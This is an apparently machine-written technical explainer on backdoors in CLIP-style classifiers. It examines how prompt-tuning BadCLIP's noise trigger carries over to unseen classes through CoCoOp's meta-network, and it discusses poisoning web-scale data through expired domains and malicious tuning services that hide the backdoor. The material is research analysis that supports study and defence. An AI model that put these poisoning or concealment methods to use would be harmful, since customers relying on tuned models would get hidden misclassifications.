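# How backdoor triggers carry over to unseen classes in CLIP-style vision-language classifiers

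## How CLIP classifies images and what a backdoor in it is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI published in 2021. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and choosing the text that matches best. Because the classes are given as text, a user can change them after training without collecting new images. Many users tune CLIP on a small set of their own labelled images, or pay another company to do it.

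A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns images that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. Research on backdoors began with classifiers that have a fixed list of classes. In CLIP, a backdoor that an attacker plants while tuning the model on one set of classes may also work on images of classes left out of the tuning.

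### Two encoders and a list of names

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its feature vector, and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Both vectors have the same length (512 numbers in the ViT-B/16 version), so they can be compared.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it between that image and every other text in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP scales every vector to length one, so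 the cosine equals the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries.

To classify an image $x$, the user writes a text $t_i$ for each of $K$ classes. With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

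where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. This function, the softmax, turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. CLIP learned it during training along with everything else. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ could not fall below 0.01.

The temperature changes how confident the output is, but not which class comes first. Suppose the class names are cat, dog and horse, and a picture of a cat has similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 with the three texts. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 27, 25 and 22. Because the softmax depends only on differences, the odds of cat against dog are $e^{27-25}=e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, and the three probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same similarities would have given 44.6%, 33.5% and 21.8%.

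The example also shows that a backdoor only needs to change the similarity scores slightly. If a pattern in the picture raised the similarity with "dog" from 0.25 to 0.29 and didn't change the other two, "dog" would lead by 0.02 and get about 88% of the probability.

If "lynx" replaces "cat" in the list, the image vector stays the same. The text encoder computes one new vector, the sum in the formula runs over the new three names, and the classifier is ready. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output serves as the weights of another network. Here, that other network is a linear classifier with one weight vector per class name. A conventional classifier has no text encoder. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* that its training converts names like "goldfish" into index numbers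 and starts each class from a random weight vector, so a new category needs new images and another round of training.

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class benchmark, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on them. The wording around the class name also affects accuracy. "Boxer" is a breed of dog in one pet dataset, but the word alone could also mean an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone, and another 3.5 by averaging across 80 such templates. CLIP's accuracy was also poor on specialised material such as satellite images and German traffic signs, and both weaknesses have led to interest in tuning it.

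### Ways of adapting CLIP

The most thorough option is full fine-tuning, which changes the weights of the encoders themselves. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) uses that name for a version that adds a linear head, a matrix with one column of weights per class, on top of the image encoder. The columns start as the text encoder's vectors for the class names, and training then changes the head and the image encoder together. The other version trains both encoders on the new data with the same contrastive loss used to train CLIP originally. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) covers both versions and counts the weights of both encoders among the trained parameters in the contrastive one.

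The choice of fine-tuning method affects which labels the classifier can use. A linear head covers only the classes in the tuning data. A user could discard the head and return to comparing images with text, but training has changed the image encoder without keeping it aligned with the text encoder. After contrastive fine-tuning, the model still normally classifies by comparing images with text. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), whose method builds on contrastive fine-tuning, handles previously unseen tasks this way. The user writes prompts for the new classes and picks the one closest to the image.

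Linear probing takes less compute because it trains only a linear head and leaves both encoders frozen. The label list is again fixed.

Prompt tuning leaves the encoders frozen as well, but works on the text side. Zhou and colleagues' method of 2021, Context Optimization or CoOp, replaces the words "a photo of a" with $M$ vectors that have the same format as word embeddings (the numerical form in which words enter the text encoder) but need not correspond to any words. To make the prompt for class $i$, CoOp puts these vectors in front of the embedded class name, $c_i$:

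$$t_i=\{v_1,\,\ldots,\,v_M,\,c_i\}$$

Training adjusts $v_1$ to $v_M$ to reduce classification errors on a few labelled images. The gradients pass back through the text encoder without altering it. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by around 15 points on average over 11 datasets. All classes share the same context vectors, and the vectors stay the same for every image, so this is a fixed prompt. (CoOp also has a variant with separate context vectors for each class, but it has none to offer for a class outside the tuning set.)

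Fixed prompts turned out to have a weakness, and it concerns exactly the new classes. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, tuned on half the classes of each dataset and tested on both halves. CoOp averaged 82.7% on the half it had trained on and 63.2% on the other half, where untuned CLIP with hand-written prompts managed 74.2%. Their remedy, Conditional Context Optimization or CoCoOp, computes the context afresh for each image. A small meta-network $h_\theta$ takes the image encoder's output and produces one vector, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

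$$v_m(x)=v_m+h_\theta(x)$$

CLIP now compares the image with an image-conditioned prompt, which is text that depends on the image. Accuracy on the new classes rose to 71.7%, but accuracy on the old ones fell by about two points.

CoCoOp still trains few parameters. Its four context vectors of 512 numbers make 2,048 parameters, and its meta-network, which reduces 512 numbers to 32 and expands them back to 512, adds 32,768, for a total of 34,816. CLIP has about 150 million. The added size doesn't explain CoCoOp's improvement over CoOp. When Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 context vectors instead of four, for a similar total, its accuracy on new ImageNet classes fell from 67.9% to 65.3%, while CoCoOp reached 70.4%. CoCoOp is slower, however, because every image needs its own pass of all the prompts through the text encoder.

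| Method | What training changes | Label list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with a linear head | Image encoder and head | Fixed to the tuned classes |
| Full fine-tuning with the contrastive loss | Both encoders | Open |
| Linear head on frozen encoders | Head only | Fixed to the tuned classes |
| Fixed prompt (CoOp) | Context vectors | Open |
| Image-conditioned prompt (CoCoOp) | Context vectors and meta-network | Open |

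Zhou and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a user might do. They tuned on the old classes, then expanded the label list to include both old and new ones. CoCoOp got 69.1% right, CoOp 65.6% and untuned CLIP 65.2%. So what the meta-network learns from one set of classes helps when new classes are added to the list.

Several later methods also address CoOp's weak performance on new classes. Among those that *MSGCoOp* (2025) describes, KgCoOp keeps the learned prompts close to hand-written ones, and MaPLe inserts learned tokens into both the image and text encoders. The two studies most relevant to backdoors and new classes both build on CoCoOp.

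### Backdoor, trigger and target

The vocabulary comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes a detector trained on US street signs that worked normally except when a stop sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. It then reported a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percent. The sticker is the trigger, and the speed-limit sign is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to every triggered image. A trigger can be any property that the attacker chooses and keeps secret. In work on CLIP, it may be a square patch in a corner, a second image blended faintly over the whole picture, a slight geometric warp, or noise too weak for a person to notice.

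Gu and colleagues also ran an early version of the new-classes experiment by retraining a backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs. When present, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. But the retrained network had a new set of outputs, so the attacker aimed only to cause wrong answers rather than one chosen answer. With CLIP, the attacker may still be able to produce a chosen answer, because the target class is a piece of text and the model can output it if that text is on the new list of classes.

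Researchers measure a backdoored model with two numbers, and *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) gives the definitions in their current form. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Writing $A(x)$ for the triggered version of image $x$, $t$ for the target class and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of test images,

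$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{k}\,p\big(y=k\mid A(x)\big)=t\Big]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the target comes out on top and 0 when it doesn't.

An attacker needs both accuracy and ASR to be high. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, the user tests the delivered model on held-out images and rejects it if accuracy falls below an agreed level, so a backdoor that lowers accuracy too much never gets used. ASR also depends on the label list, because CLIP chooses only among the names on it. If the target's name is missing, ASR is zero however strongly the trigger acts. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, therefore add the target's name to the list of unseen classes before testing on it.

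### Two kinds of attacker

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may have access only to the training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to attack CLIP in this way. They took ordinary images, added a small checkerboard patch to each, paired them with captions that mentioned the target class, and mixed the pairs into a training set of three million. CLIP's training has no labels for an attacker to set, so the poisoned pairs can only pull the vector of a patched image towards the vectors of the captions. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions so that moving the image vectors would be easier than moving all the text vectors. The image vectors did move, and pairs of patched images ended up with an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of natural images.

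With 300 poisoned images, 0.01% of the data, they reached an ASR of 50%. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), 75 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same name and size gave an ASR of 95%. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore seems to depend a good deal on the set-up, but it is very small in both cases. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that attacks on conventional classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the data. They add that the threat is practical because curators of web-scale datasets typically store links to images, not the images themselves, so an attacker can buy expired domains and serve poisoned pictures from the old addresses.

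The other kind of attacker runs the training, which Huang and colleagues call training manipulation, as opposed to data poisoning. A customer sends data to an outside service and gets back a tuned model. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the service can poison the data and do anything else, including changing the learning rate or setting weights by hand, as long as the model has the expected architecture and passes the accuracy check. The service can also write its own training objective to optimize the trigger and the model together. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) does this with an image-conditioned prompt. Another group's attack has the same name, so "prompt-tuning BadCLIP" is a clearer label for this one.

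Bai and colleagues assume a malicious prompt-learning service with 16 training images per class. The service may not have images of the classes the customer will eventually use, so part of the attacker's goal is for the backdoor to carry over to new classes. Jindal and colleagues assume a provider who receives the customer's own data, appears to follow the agreed tuning procedure, and leaves both encoders unchanged. The backdoor is in the meta-network, so a customer who compared the encoders with the public originals would find no difference.

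An attacker who only supplies data has less control over where the backdoor is stored, because poisoned examples can change only the weights the victim chooses to train. Those may be 150 million encoder weights or 2,048 numbers in a fixed prompt.

Bai and colleagues compare their attack qualitatively with earlier ones, marking backdoors from prompt learning as able to generalise and backdoors from fine-tuning the image encoder or training a linear classifier as unable to. Work by Carlini and Terzis gives some reason to doubt the claim about encoders. They poisoned a set of web captions, then measured their attack with a classifier built from ImageNet's class names. That list was not used in training, although the captions surely mentioned many of the same objects. Resolving this requires finding out, for each way of tuning, which part of the model learns the link from trigger to target and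 whether that part still acts when the class names are new.

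## How carry-over to unseen classes is measured

Researchers test carry-over by tuning a model on some of a dataset's classes and then adding the trigger to images of the classes they left out. If the model assigns these images to the target class about as often as it does triggered images of the classes it was tuned on, the backdoor has carried over. The percentage of images assigned to the target class is easy to misread because it depends on how many names are on the label list and on how a clean model would classify the same images.

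### Splitting the classes

The procedure is the one Zhou and colleagues used to compare CoOp and CoCoOp on 11 datasets. They split each dataset's classes into two halves with no overlap, tuned on one half with 16 images per class, and tested on both halves with the dataset's original test images. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, the tuned half included "arrival gate" and "cathedral", and the other half included "wind farm".

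Bai and colleagues kept this set-up and added a backdoor, then measured clean accuracy and ASR on both the seen and unseen classes of each dataset. Jindal and colleagues did the same on ten of the 11 datasets, leaving out StanfordCars.

The target is one of the seen classes, and Jindal and colleagues add its name to the unseen label list. Bai and colleagues are less explicit. They take the first class of the training set as the target and "use it during validation under transfer settings". The instructions published with their code include a separate script for testing on Caltech101's unseen classes but don't describe the label list. Still, they report an ASR of 99% on unseen classes, which they couldn't have measured without the target's name on the list.

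Neither paper specifies whether triggered images of the target class count towards ASR. They probably shouldn't, because a model that ignores the trigger will still label most of them as the target. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, has only ten classes, so the target makes up about a fifth of the seen half. Jindal and colleagues' clean model classifies 91% of that half correctly. If it does about as well on the target class, counting those images would give it an ASR of about 18% on the seen half without any backdoor. The unseen half contains no images of the target, so counting them would raise ASR only on the seen half and make a weak backdoor appear to carry over less well than it does. The choice makes little difference for an attack that succeeds on nearly every image.

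### What counts as unseen

In this protocol, an unseen class is one with no images, poisoned or clean, in the tuning data. It is unseen only in the sense that the prompt or meta-network was not trained on it. CLIP's pre-training data surely include pictures of wind farms, for example, and the text encoder already produces a sensible vector for the name.

"Unseen" can also describe a whole dataset. Bai and colleagues tuned on ImageNet and tested on ten other datasets, which changes the kind of image as well as the class names. Some classes may still overlap, since OxfordPets includes dog breeds that are also in ImageNet. They also tested on variants of ImageNet that keep its classes but change the image style, such as one made of sketches.

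The word is used differently in work on captioning models. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed every caption containing "cat" from the training data. Their attack still made LLaVA stop using the word for cats in 34.1% to 98.9% of cases, depending on the dataset. These rates aren't comparable with ASR on CLIP's unseen classes because the attack adds no pattern to the image, and the missing label is the one the attacker wants to suppress rather than produce.

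### Gap, retained share and harmonic mean

Let $s$ be the ASR on seen classes and $u$ the ASR on unseen classes. Three quantities compare them:

$$G=s-u,\qquad R=\frac{u}{s},\qquad H=\frac{2su}{s+u}$$

$G$ is the transfer gap in percentage points, and it is negative when the trigger works better on unseen classes. $R$ is the share of the seen-class ASR that the backdoor retains on unseen classes, and $H$ is the harmonic mean. Jindal and colleagues report $G$, and Bai and colleagues report $H$.

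For a worked example, take the backdoor that Bai and colleagues planted in a fixed prompt. Its ASR, averaged over 11 datasets, was 95.31% on seen classes and 2.21% on unseen ones. The gap is 93.10 points, the retained share is 2.3%, and the harmonic mean is

$$H=\frac{2\times 95.31\times 2.21}{95.31+2.21}\approx 4.32$$

The harmonic mean is much lower than the ordinary average of the two rates because the smaller rate dominates it. The ordinary average is 48.76%, which would suggest that the attack works about half the time. Dividing the top and bottom of the harmonic mean formula by $s$ gives $H=2u/(1+u/s)$, so when $u$ is tiny compared with $s$, $H$ is close to $2u$ and $s$ hardly matters. An ASR of 100% on seen classes would leave $H$ at 4.32, while doubling the unseen ASR to 4.42% would raise it to about 8.4.

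Zhou and colleagues took the harmonic mean from zero-shot learning, the study of how to recognise classes without any training images of them. It stops a method from scoring well on the trained classes alone. As a measure of carry-over, though, it doesn't distinguish a backdoor that carries over poorly from one that is weak on all classes. A backdoor that worked on 4.32% of images in each half would also have a harmonic mean of 4.32, although it would have carried over completely.

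The gap between seen and unseen ASR can also mislead, because it doesn't account for how high the seen ASR was. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, SIBA, an attack that slightly changes about 3% of an image's pixels, had an ASR of 19.90% on ImageNet's seen classes and 13.97% on its unseen classes. Their Blended attack, which overlays visible noise on the whole image, had 99.83% and 92.47% on OxfordPets. SIBA's gap is smaller, at 5.93 points against 7.36, but SIBA lost 30% of its seen-class ASR and Blended only 7%. The retained share shows this difference, but it is unstable when the seen ASR is low, because a few points of random variation can then change it a lot. It makes sense to report both rates and treat anything computed from them as a summary.

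The harmonic mean also depends on the order of averaging. Bai and colleagues compute $H$ for each dataset and then average the results, which gives 3.81 for the fixed prompt. Zhou and colleagues average the rates first, which would give 4.32. For CoCoOp, Bai and colleagues report a harmonic mean of 75.44 and Zhou and colleagues report 75.83, even though the accuracies on the individual datasets are identical. Averaging $H$ across datasets never gives a higher number than averaging the rates first, and the difference grows when the datasets vary a lot.

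### Chance and the clean model

A model that guessed at random would also assign some images to the target. With $K_u$ unseen classes plus the target on the list, it would do so at a rate of

$$c=\frac{1}{K_u+1}$$

The datasets differ enormously in size, and so does this rate:

| Dataset | Classes in total | Names on the unseen list | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 10 | 6 | 16.7% |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 19 or 20 | about 5% |
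| DTD (textures) | 47 | 24 or 25 | about 4% |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 52 | 1.9% |
| SUN397 | 397 | 199 or 200 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 501 | 0.2% |

The same ASR can therefore mean quite different things on two datasets. Jindal and colleagues built a variant of prompt-tuning BadCLIP to evade their own detector, and its ASR on EuroSAT's unseen classes was 20.18%, only 3.5 points above chance. SIBA's ASR on ImageNet was lower, at 13.97%, but about 70 times the chance rate. The formula $(u-c)/(1-c)$ rescales each ASR so that chance becomes 0 and perfect success stays at 100%. It gives about 4% for EuroSAT and 14% for ImageNet, which reverses the order.

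Chance is still only a rough baseline, because a trained classifier doesn't spread its mistakes evenly over the list. The target is the only name on the unseen list that the model was tuned on. Zhou and colleagues connect weak performance on new classes with "seen-class bias", a problem known from zero-shot learning in which models favour the classes they were trained on. If CLIP has this bias after prompt tuning, a clean model will choose the target more often than chance. But if the target looks nothing like the unseen classes, a clean model might almost never choose it. Researchers can measure the actual rate by tuning a clean model on the same images and counting how often it chooses the target.

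The clean model should be tested on triggered images as well as ordinary ones, because some triggers can push images towards a class without any backdoor. For each of 50 classes in Caltech101, Jindal and colleagues used gradient descent to search for faint noise that would make a clean model assign unrelated photographs to that class. The noise worked on 7.51% of photographs for the class that served as the target in their attacks and on 33.9% for the most susceptible other class, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

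Prompt-tuning BadCLIP also finds its trigger by gradient descent, and for the first three epochs it changes only the noise, not the model. Some of its success might therefore come from noise that would fool a clean model too. If $b$ is the share of triggered unseen-class images that a clean model assigns to the target, the backdoor accounts for $u-b$. On ImageNet, where $u$ is 99%, $b$ would have to be very large to change the conclusion, but on EuroSAT, where $u$ is 20.18%, $b$ could easily account for the whole effect.

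Neither paper reports $b$. Jindal and colleagues trained a clean model for every dataset but left its ASR columns blank, and Bai and colleagues give only clean accuracy for the unattacked methods in their comparison. Anyone who still has the triggers and the clean models could easily measure $b$, since this needs no further training.

### What the protocol leaves out

Each reported number comes from very few trained models. Bai and colleagues average three runs but don't report the spread between them. Jindal and colleagues trained 50 models in total, one for each combination of dataset and attack plus one clean model per dataset. The standard deviations they report for each dataset show how much results differ between attacks, not how much one attack's results would vary if it were repeated.

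One attack tested in both papers gives some idea of that variation. Both report a seen ASR of 99.9% for prompt-tuning BadCLIP on FGVCAircraft, a dataset of aircraft models. On the unseen classes, Bai and colleagues got 99.43% and Jindal and colleagues got 91.72%. The gap between seen and unseen classes was about half a point in the first paper and more than eight points in the second, even though Jindal and colleagues followed the first paper's set-up. Random variation between runs or a small difference in implementation could explain this. A difference of a few points between two attacks or two datasets is therefore weak evidence that carry-over differs between them.

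The choice of classes is another source of error that more runs wouldn't remove. Bai and colleagues use the first class of each dataset as the target by default, so a dataset's result may partly reflect how that one name compares with the unseen names. The two halves also differ in difficulty. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, untuned CLIP, for which every class is equally unseen, scored about five points lower on the tuned half than on the other, and more than 11 points lower on StanfordCars. A gap in ASR could likewise come from which classes are in each half. Swapping the halves and repeating the attack would separate this effect from a real loss of carry-over, but neither group reports doing so.

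The label list is also shorter than the one many customers would use, because it leaves out every seen class except the target. In CoOp and CoCoOp, the similarity between an image and a name doesn't depend on the other names on the list. Adding the remaining seen classes therefore can't make a failed attack succeed, but it can make a successful one fail if an added name scores higher than the target. The published unseen-class figures are thus upper limits for the longer list. The size of the drop would depend on the target's lead, which ASR doesn't measure.

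Finally, the unseen classes differ from the seen ones only in their names and contents. The unseen half of Flowers102 is still photographs of flowers, and the unseen half of EuroSAT is still satellite images at the same scale. A customer's new classes might show a different kind of subject or be photographed with a different camera. The basic split between seen and unseen classes doesn't test such changes, though Bai and colleagues' tests on other datasets partly do.

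## Why image-conditioned prompts carry a trigger to new classes and fixed prompts do not

In the one study that compared the two kinds of learned prompt, a backdoor in an image-conditioned prompt worked on nearly all images of unseen classes, while a backdoor in a fixed prompt worked on almost none. This is probably because an image-conditioned prompt lets the trigger change the text vectors as well as the image vector. The trigger changes the text vector for every name on the label list, including names that were not in the tuning data.

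### How prompt-tuning BadCLIP works

Prompt-tuning BadCLIP adds a second training goal to CoCoOp. Bai and colleagues keep the encoders frozen and train the trigger along with the meta-network. The trigger is a noise pattern $\delta$ the same size as the image. The attacker adds the same pattern to every image, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Clean and triggered images have an average structural similarity of 0.96, on a measure where identical images score 1.

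Let $\theta$ stand for the trainable parameters of the prompt and $t$ for the target class. Training minimises the sum of two losses, subject to the limit on the noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log p_\theta(y=t\mid x+\delta)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cle}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training images. The negative logarithm is about 0.01 when the probability is 99% and about 2.3 when it is 10%, so each loss falls as the desired class becomes more probable.

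The trigger loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}}$, is low when CLIP assigns triggered images to the target. Training can lower it by changing the noise or the meta-network. The clean loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cle}}$, is the ordinary CoCoOp loss on unmodified images with their correct labels, so it does not depend on the noise. Without the clean loss, the meta-network could lower the trigger loss by producing a prompt that favours the target for every image, which a customer would notice immediately.

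Both losses compute the softmax over only the seen class names, so training does not reward the attack for working on unseen classes, and any carry-over to them is a by-product.

Bai and colleagues found that training the noise and the meta-network together from the start gave slightly worse results, perhaps because the two losses compete. They therefore train the noise alone for three epochs, using a meta-network with random weights, and then train both for ten. The trigger still carries over to unseen classes without this warm-up, with an average ASR of 98.43%, compared with 99.02% when the warm-up is used.

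With a fixed prompt, the noise can affect CLIP's answer only by changing the image vector. When the prompt is image-conditioned, the meta-network takes the image vector as its input, so the noise also changes the context and, through the frozen text encoder, the text vector of every class on the list.

### The comparison with a fixed prompt

To find out whether the route through the text matters, Bai and colleagues trained a fixed prompt together with a noise trigger and kept the other settings of their attack. These are the averages over 11 datasets:

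| | Fixed prompt | Image-conditioned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, seen classes | 95.31% | 99.52% |
| ASR, unseen classes | 2.21% | 99.02% |
| Clean accuracy, seen classes | 76.19% | 79.55% |
| Clean accuracy, unseen classes | 62.73% | 69.86% |

An ASR of 2.21% is no better than chance. If the target's name was on every unseen list, random guessing would pick it about 3.4% of the time on average, and EuroSAT, with its six names, would account for 1.5 points of that. The trigger may still have made the model predict the target for a few images that a clean model would have classified correctly, but the effect is too small to be useful to an attacker.

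The backdoor also seems to have reduced clean accuracy more for the fixed prompt than for the image-conditioned one. Ordinary CoCoOp gets 80.47% on the seen classes, so the image-conditioned prompt lost about one point. Ordinary CoOp gets 82.69%, 6.5 points more than the backdoored fixed prompt. Some of that 6.5-point gap may come from the training schedule, because the CoOp figure is from Zhou and colleagues' separate experiment. But one would expect a loss of accuracy if a single set of context vectors has to classify clean images correctly and also send triggered ones to the target.

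### How changing the text helps on new names

CLIP assigns a triggered image to the target when the target's similarity is higher than that of every other name. Write $g_k$ for the text vector of class $k$ under a fixed prompt, and $\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ for the shift that the noise causes in the image vector. The target's lead over class $k$ is then

$$f(x+\delta)\cdot(g_t-g_k)=f(x)\cdot(g_t-g_k)+\Delta\cdot(g_t-g_k)$$

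The term with $f(x)$ is the lead without a trigger, which is normally negative for a picture of class $k$. The term with $\Delta$ is the trigger's contribution. Training makes this contribution large enough for the seen names by adjusting both the noise, which changes $\Delta$, and the context vectors, which changes $g_t-g_k$. An unseen name has a different text vector, and training does nothing to make the contribution large for it.

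With an image-conditioned prompt the text vectors depend on the image, so the target's lead becomes

$$f(x+\delta)\cdot\big(g_t(x+\delta)-g_k(x+\delta)\big)$$

and the trigger can change all three vectors.

Suppose the target class is "cat", the tuning data includes dogs, and horses are an unseen class.

| Image | Prompt | Trigger | Similarity with "cat" | Similarity with correct name | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
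| Dog (seen) | Fixed | No | 0.22 | 0.27 | Dog |
| Dog (seen) | Fixed | Yes | 0.25 | 0.21 | Cat |
| Horse (unseen) | Fixed | No | 0.21 | 0.27 | Horse |
| Horse (unseen) | Fixed | Yes | 0.24 | 0.26 | Horse |
| Horse (unseen) | Image-conditioned | Yes | 0.28 | 0.22 | Cat |

With the fixed prompt, the trigger raises the dog picture's similarity with "cat" by 0.03 and lowers its similarity with "dog" by 0.06. "Dog" was on the list during training, so training adjusted the noise and the context until "cat" won. On the horse picture, the trigger also raises "cat" by 0.03 but lowers "horse" by only 0.01, so "horse" still wins by 0.02.

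In the last row, suppose the change in the image vector has very little effect, raising the similarity with "cat" from 0.21 to 0.22 and leaving "horse" at 0.27. The meta-network now produces a different context, which goes in front of both names. The new text vectors raise the similarity with "cat" by 0.06 and lower the similarity with "horse" by 0.05, although "horse" was never in the training data.

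The text encoder processes the context and the class name together, so the same context can help one name and hurt another. During training, the context for triggered images had to make the target score higher than every seen name (500 for ImageNet). A context that does this could well make the target score higher than unseen names too.

A fixed context also stands in front of every name, but it doesn't have the same effect, probably because it is used to classify clean images as well. Favouring the target over everything else would ruin clean accuracy, so training is left with smaller adjustments that suit the seen names in particular. An image-conditioned prompt uses a different context for clean images, so its context for triggered images can favour the target without ruining clean accuracy.

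A fixed-prompt attack could carry over to new classes if the noise moved the image vector so close to the target's text vector that the target scored higher than any other class name. Noise this faint may not move the vector that far while the encoder is frozen. The noise that Jindal and colleagues found for the target class of their clean Caltech101 model worked on only 7.51% of photographs.

A fixed prompt's text vectors can't respond to a trigger because of how the method works. The ASR figures are measurements, but it is an inference from them that a fixed-prompt attack fits itself to the seen names and that the triggered context affects new names the same way as old ones. A direct test of both inferences would record the similarity of triggered images with each unseen name, before and after the trigger changes the text.

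### Evidence from the feature vectors

Bai and colleagues measured similarities only between the image and the target. They gave the image encoder either a clean or a triggered image, computed the target's prompt from either version, and compared all four combinations. The similarity was highest on average when both inputs were triggered. So the change in the text brings the target closer to the image, adding to any effect of the change in the image vector. But the classifier chooses the target only if its similarity is higher than those of the other names, which this comparison doesn't include. The new context might also push the other names away from the image.

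Their other piece of evidence is a t-SNE plot covering ten random ImageNet classes. This kind of plot draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. Triggered images usually form one cluster in backdoored classifiers that use images alone, but in prompt-tuning BadCLIP they remained separable by class. Bai and colleagues take this as an indirect sign that the text contributes a lot to the misclassification.

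The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classes could stay separate even if the attack worked entirely through the image vector. If the noise added the same shift to every image vector, the triggered vectors would be as far apart as the clean ones, but all of them could still end up closest to the target's text.

In *BAPLe*, an attack on medical models, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in fixed prompts, so their trigger couldn't change the text. The trigger moved and rearranged the clusters of images but didn't merge them into one. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) saw the same when they reproduced the attack in *BAPLe++*. They suggest that the learned prompt helps align triggered images with the target, so the image vectors don't have to collapse into one cluster. This may be right, but it applies to fixed prompts as much as to image-conditioned ones,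 so it can't explain why only image-conditioned prompts carry the trigger to new classes.

Jindal and colleagues provide better evidence because they examined the meta-network directly. In a model with the prompt-tuning BadCLIP backdoor, the image vectors of clean and triggered images overlapped substantially, but the meta-network's outputs for triggered images formed a tight cluster. The trigger also moved the target class's text vector a long way, whereas in a clean model a slight change to the image hardly moved it.

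The meta-network receives only the image vector, so it must be detecting a difference that the plot of image vectors doesn't show. The noise may shift every 512-dimensional vector slightly in a direction in which ordinary images hardly vary. A small network can learn to amplify such a shift, even though the two sets of points overlap in the two-dimensional plot.

The collapse has a useful consequence. Suppose the meta-network gave exactly the same output, $h^*$, for every triggered image. The prompt for class $k$ would then be

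$$\{v_1+h^*,\,\ldots,\,v_M+h^*,\,c_k\}$$

for all of them. The backdoored model would amount to an ordinary CoCoOp classifier for clean images plus a fixed malicious prompt that it uses only when the trigger is present.

For such a model, the trigger would carry over to a new class only if the meta-network produced $h^*$ for triggered images of that class and the malicious prompt ranked the target above the new class's name. Jindal and colleagues' plots support the first condition, since they used images from outside the distribution of the tuning data. Nobody seems to have tested the second on its own, but an ASR of 99% on unseen classes would be hard to explain without it.

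### Reproductions and missing controls

Jindal and colleagues reproduced the result for image-conditioned prompts. Over ten datasets, their version of prompt-tuning BadCLIP had an average attack success rate of 99.04% on seen classes and 96.70% on unseen ones. They also trained CoCoOp with triggers fixed in advance. One of these, the visible Blended trigger, averaged 97.65% on unseen classes, so carry-over doesn't require the attacker to optimize the trigger together with the meta-network. All their prompt-tuning experiments use CoCoOp, so the results don't show whether fixed prompts fail.

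A third group took the attack apart. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the backdoored prompt and the trigger with clean versions in turn:

| Prompt | Trigger | Share assigned to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Present | 100.00% |
| Backdoored | Absent | 10.02% |
| Clean | Present | 9.98% |
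| Clean | Absent | 10.19% |

Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so an accurate model without a backdoor would assign about 10% of images to the target class if the count includes images of that class. The noise therefore had no measurable effect on a model with a clean prompt. This control, which Bai and colleagues and Jindal and colleagues both omitted, shows that on CIFAR-10 the trigger is not simply noise that would fool any CLIP model. The figures don't separate tuned classes from held-out ones, and ten common categories are a narrow test.

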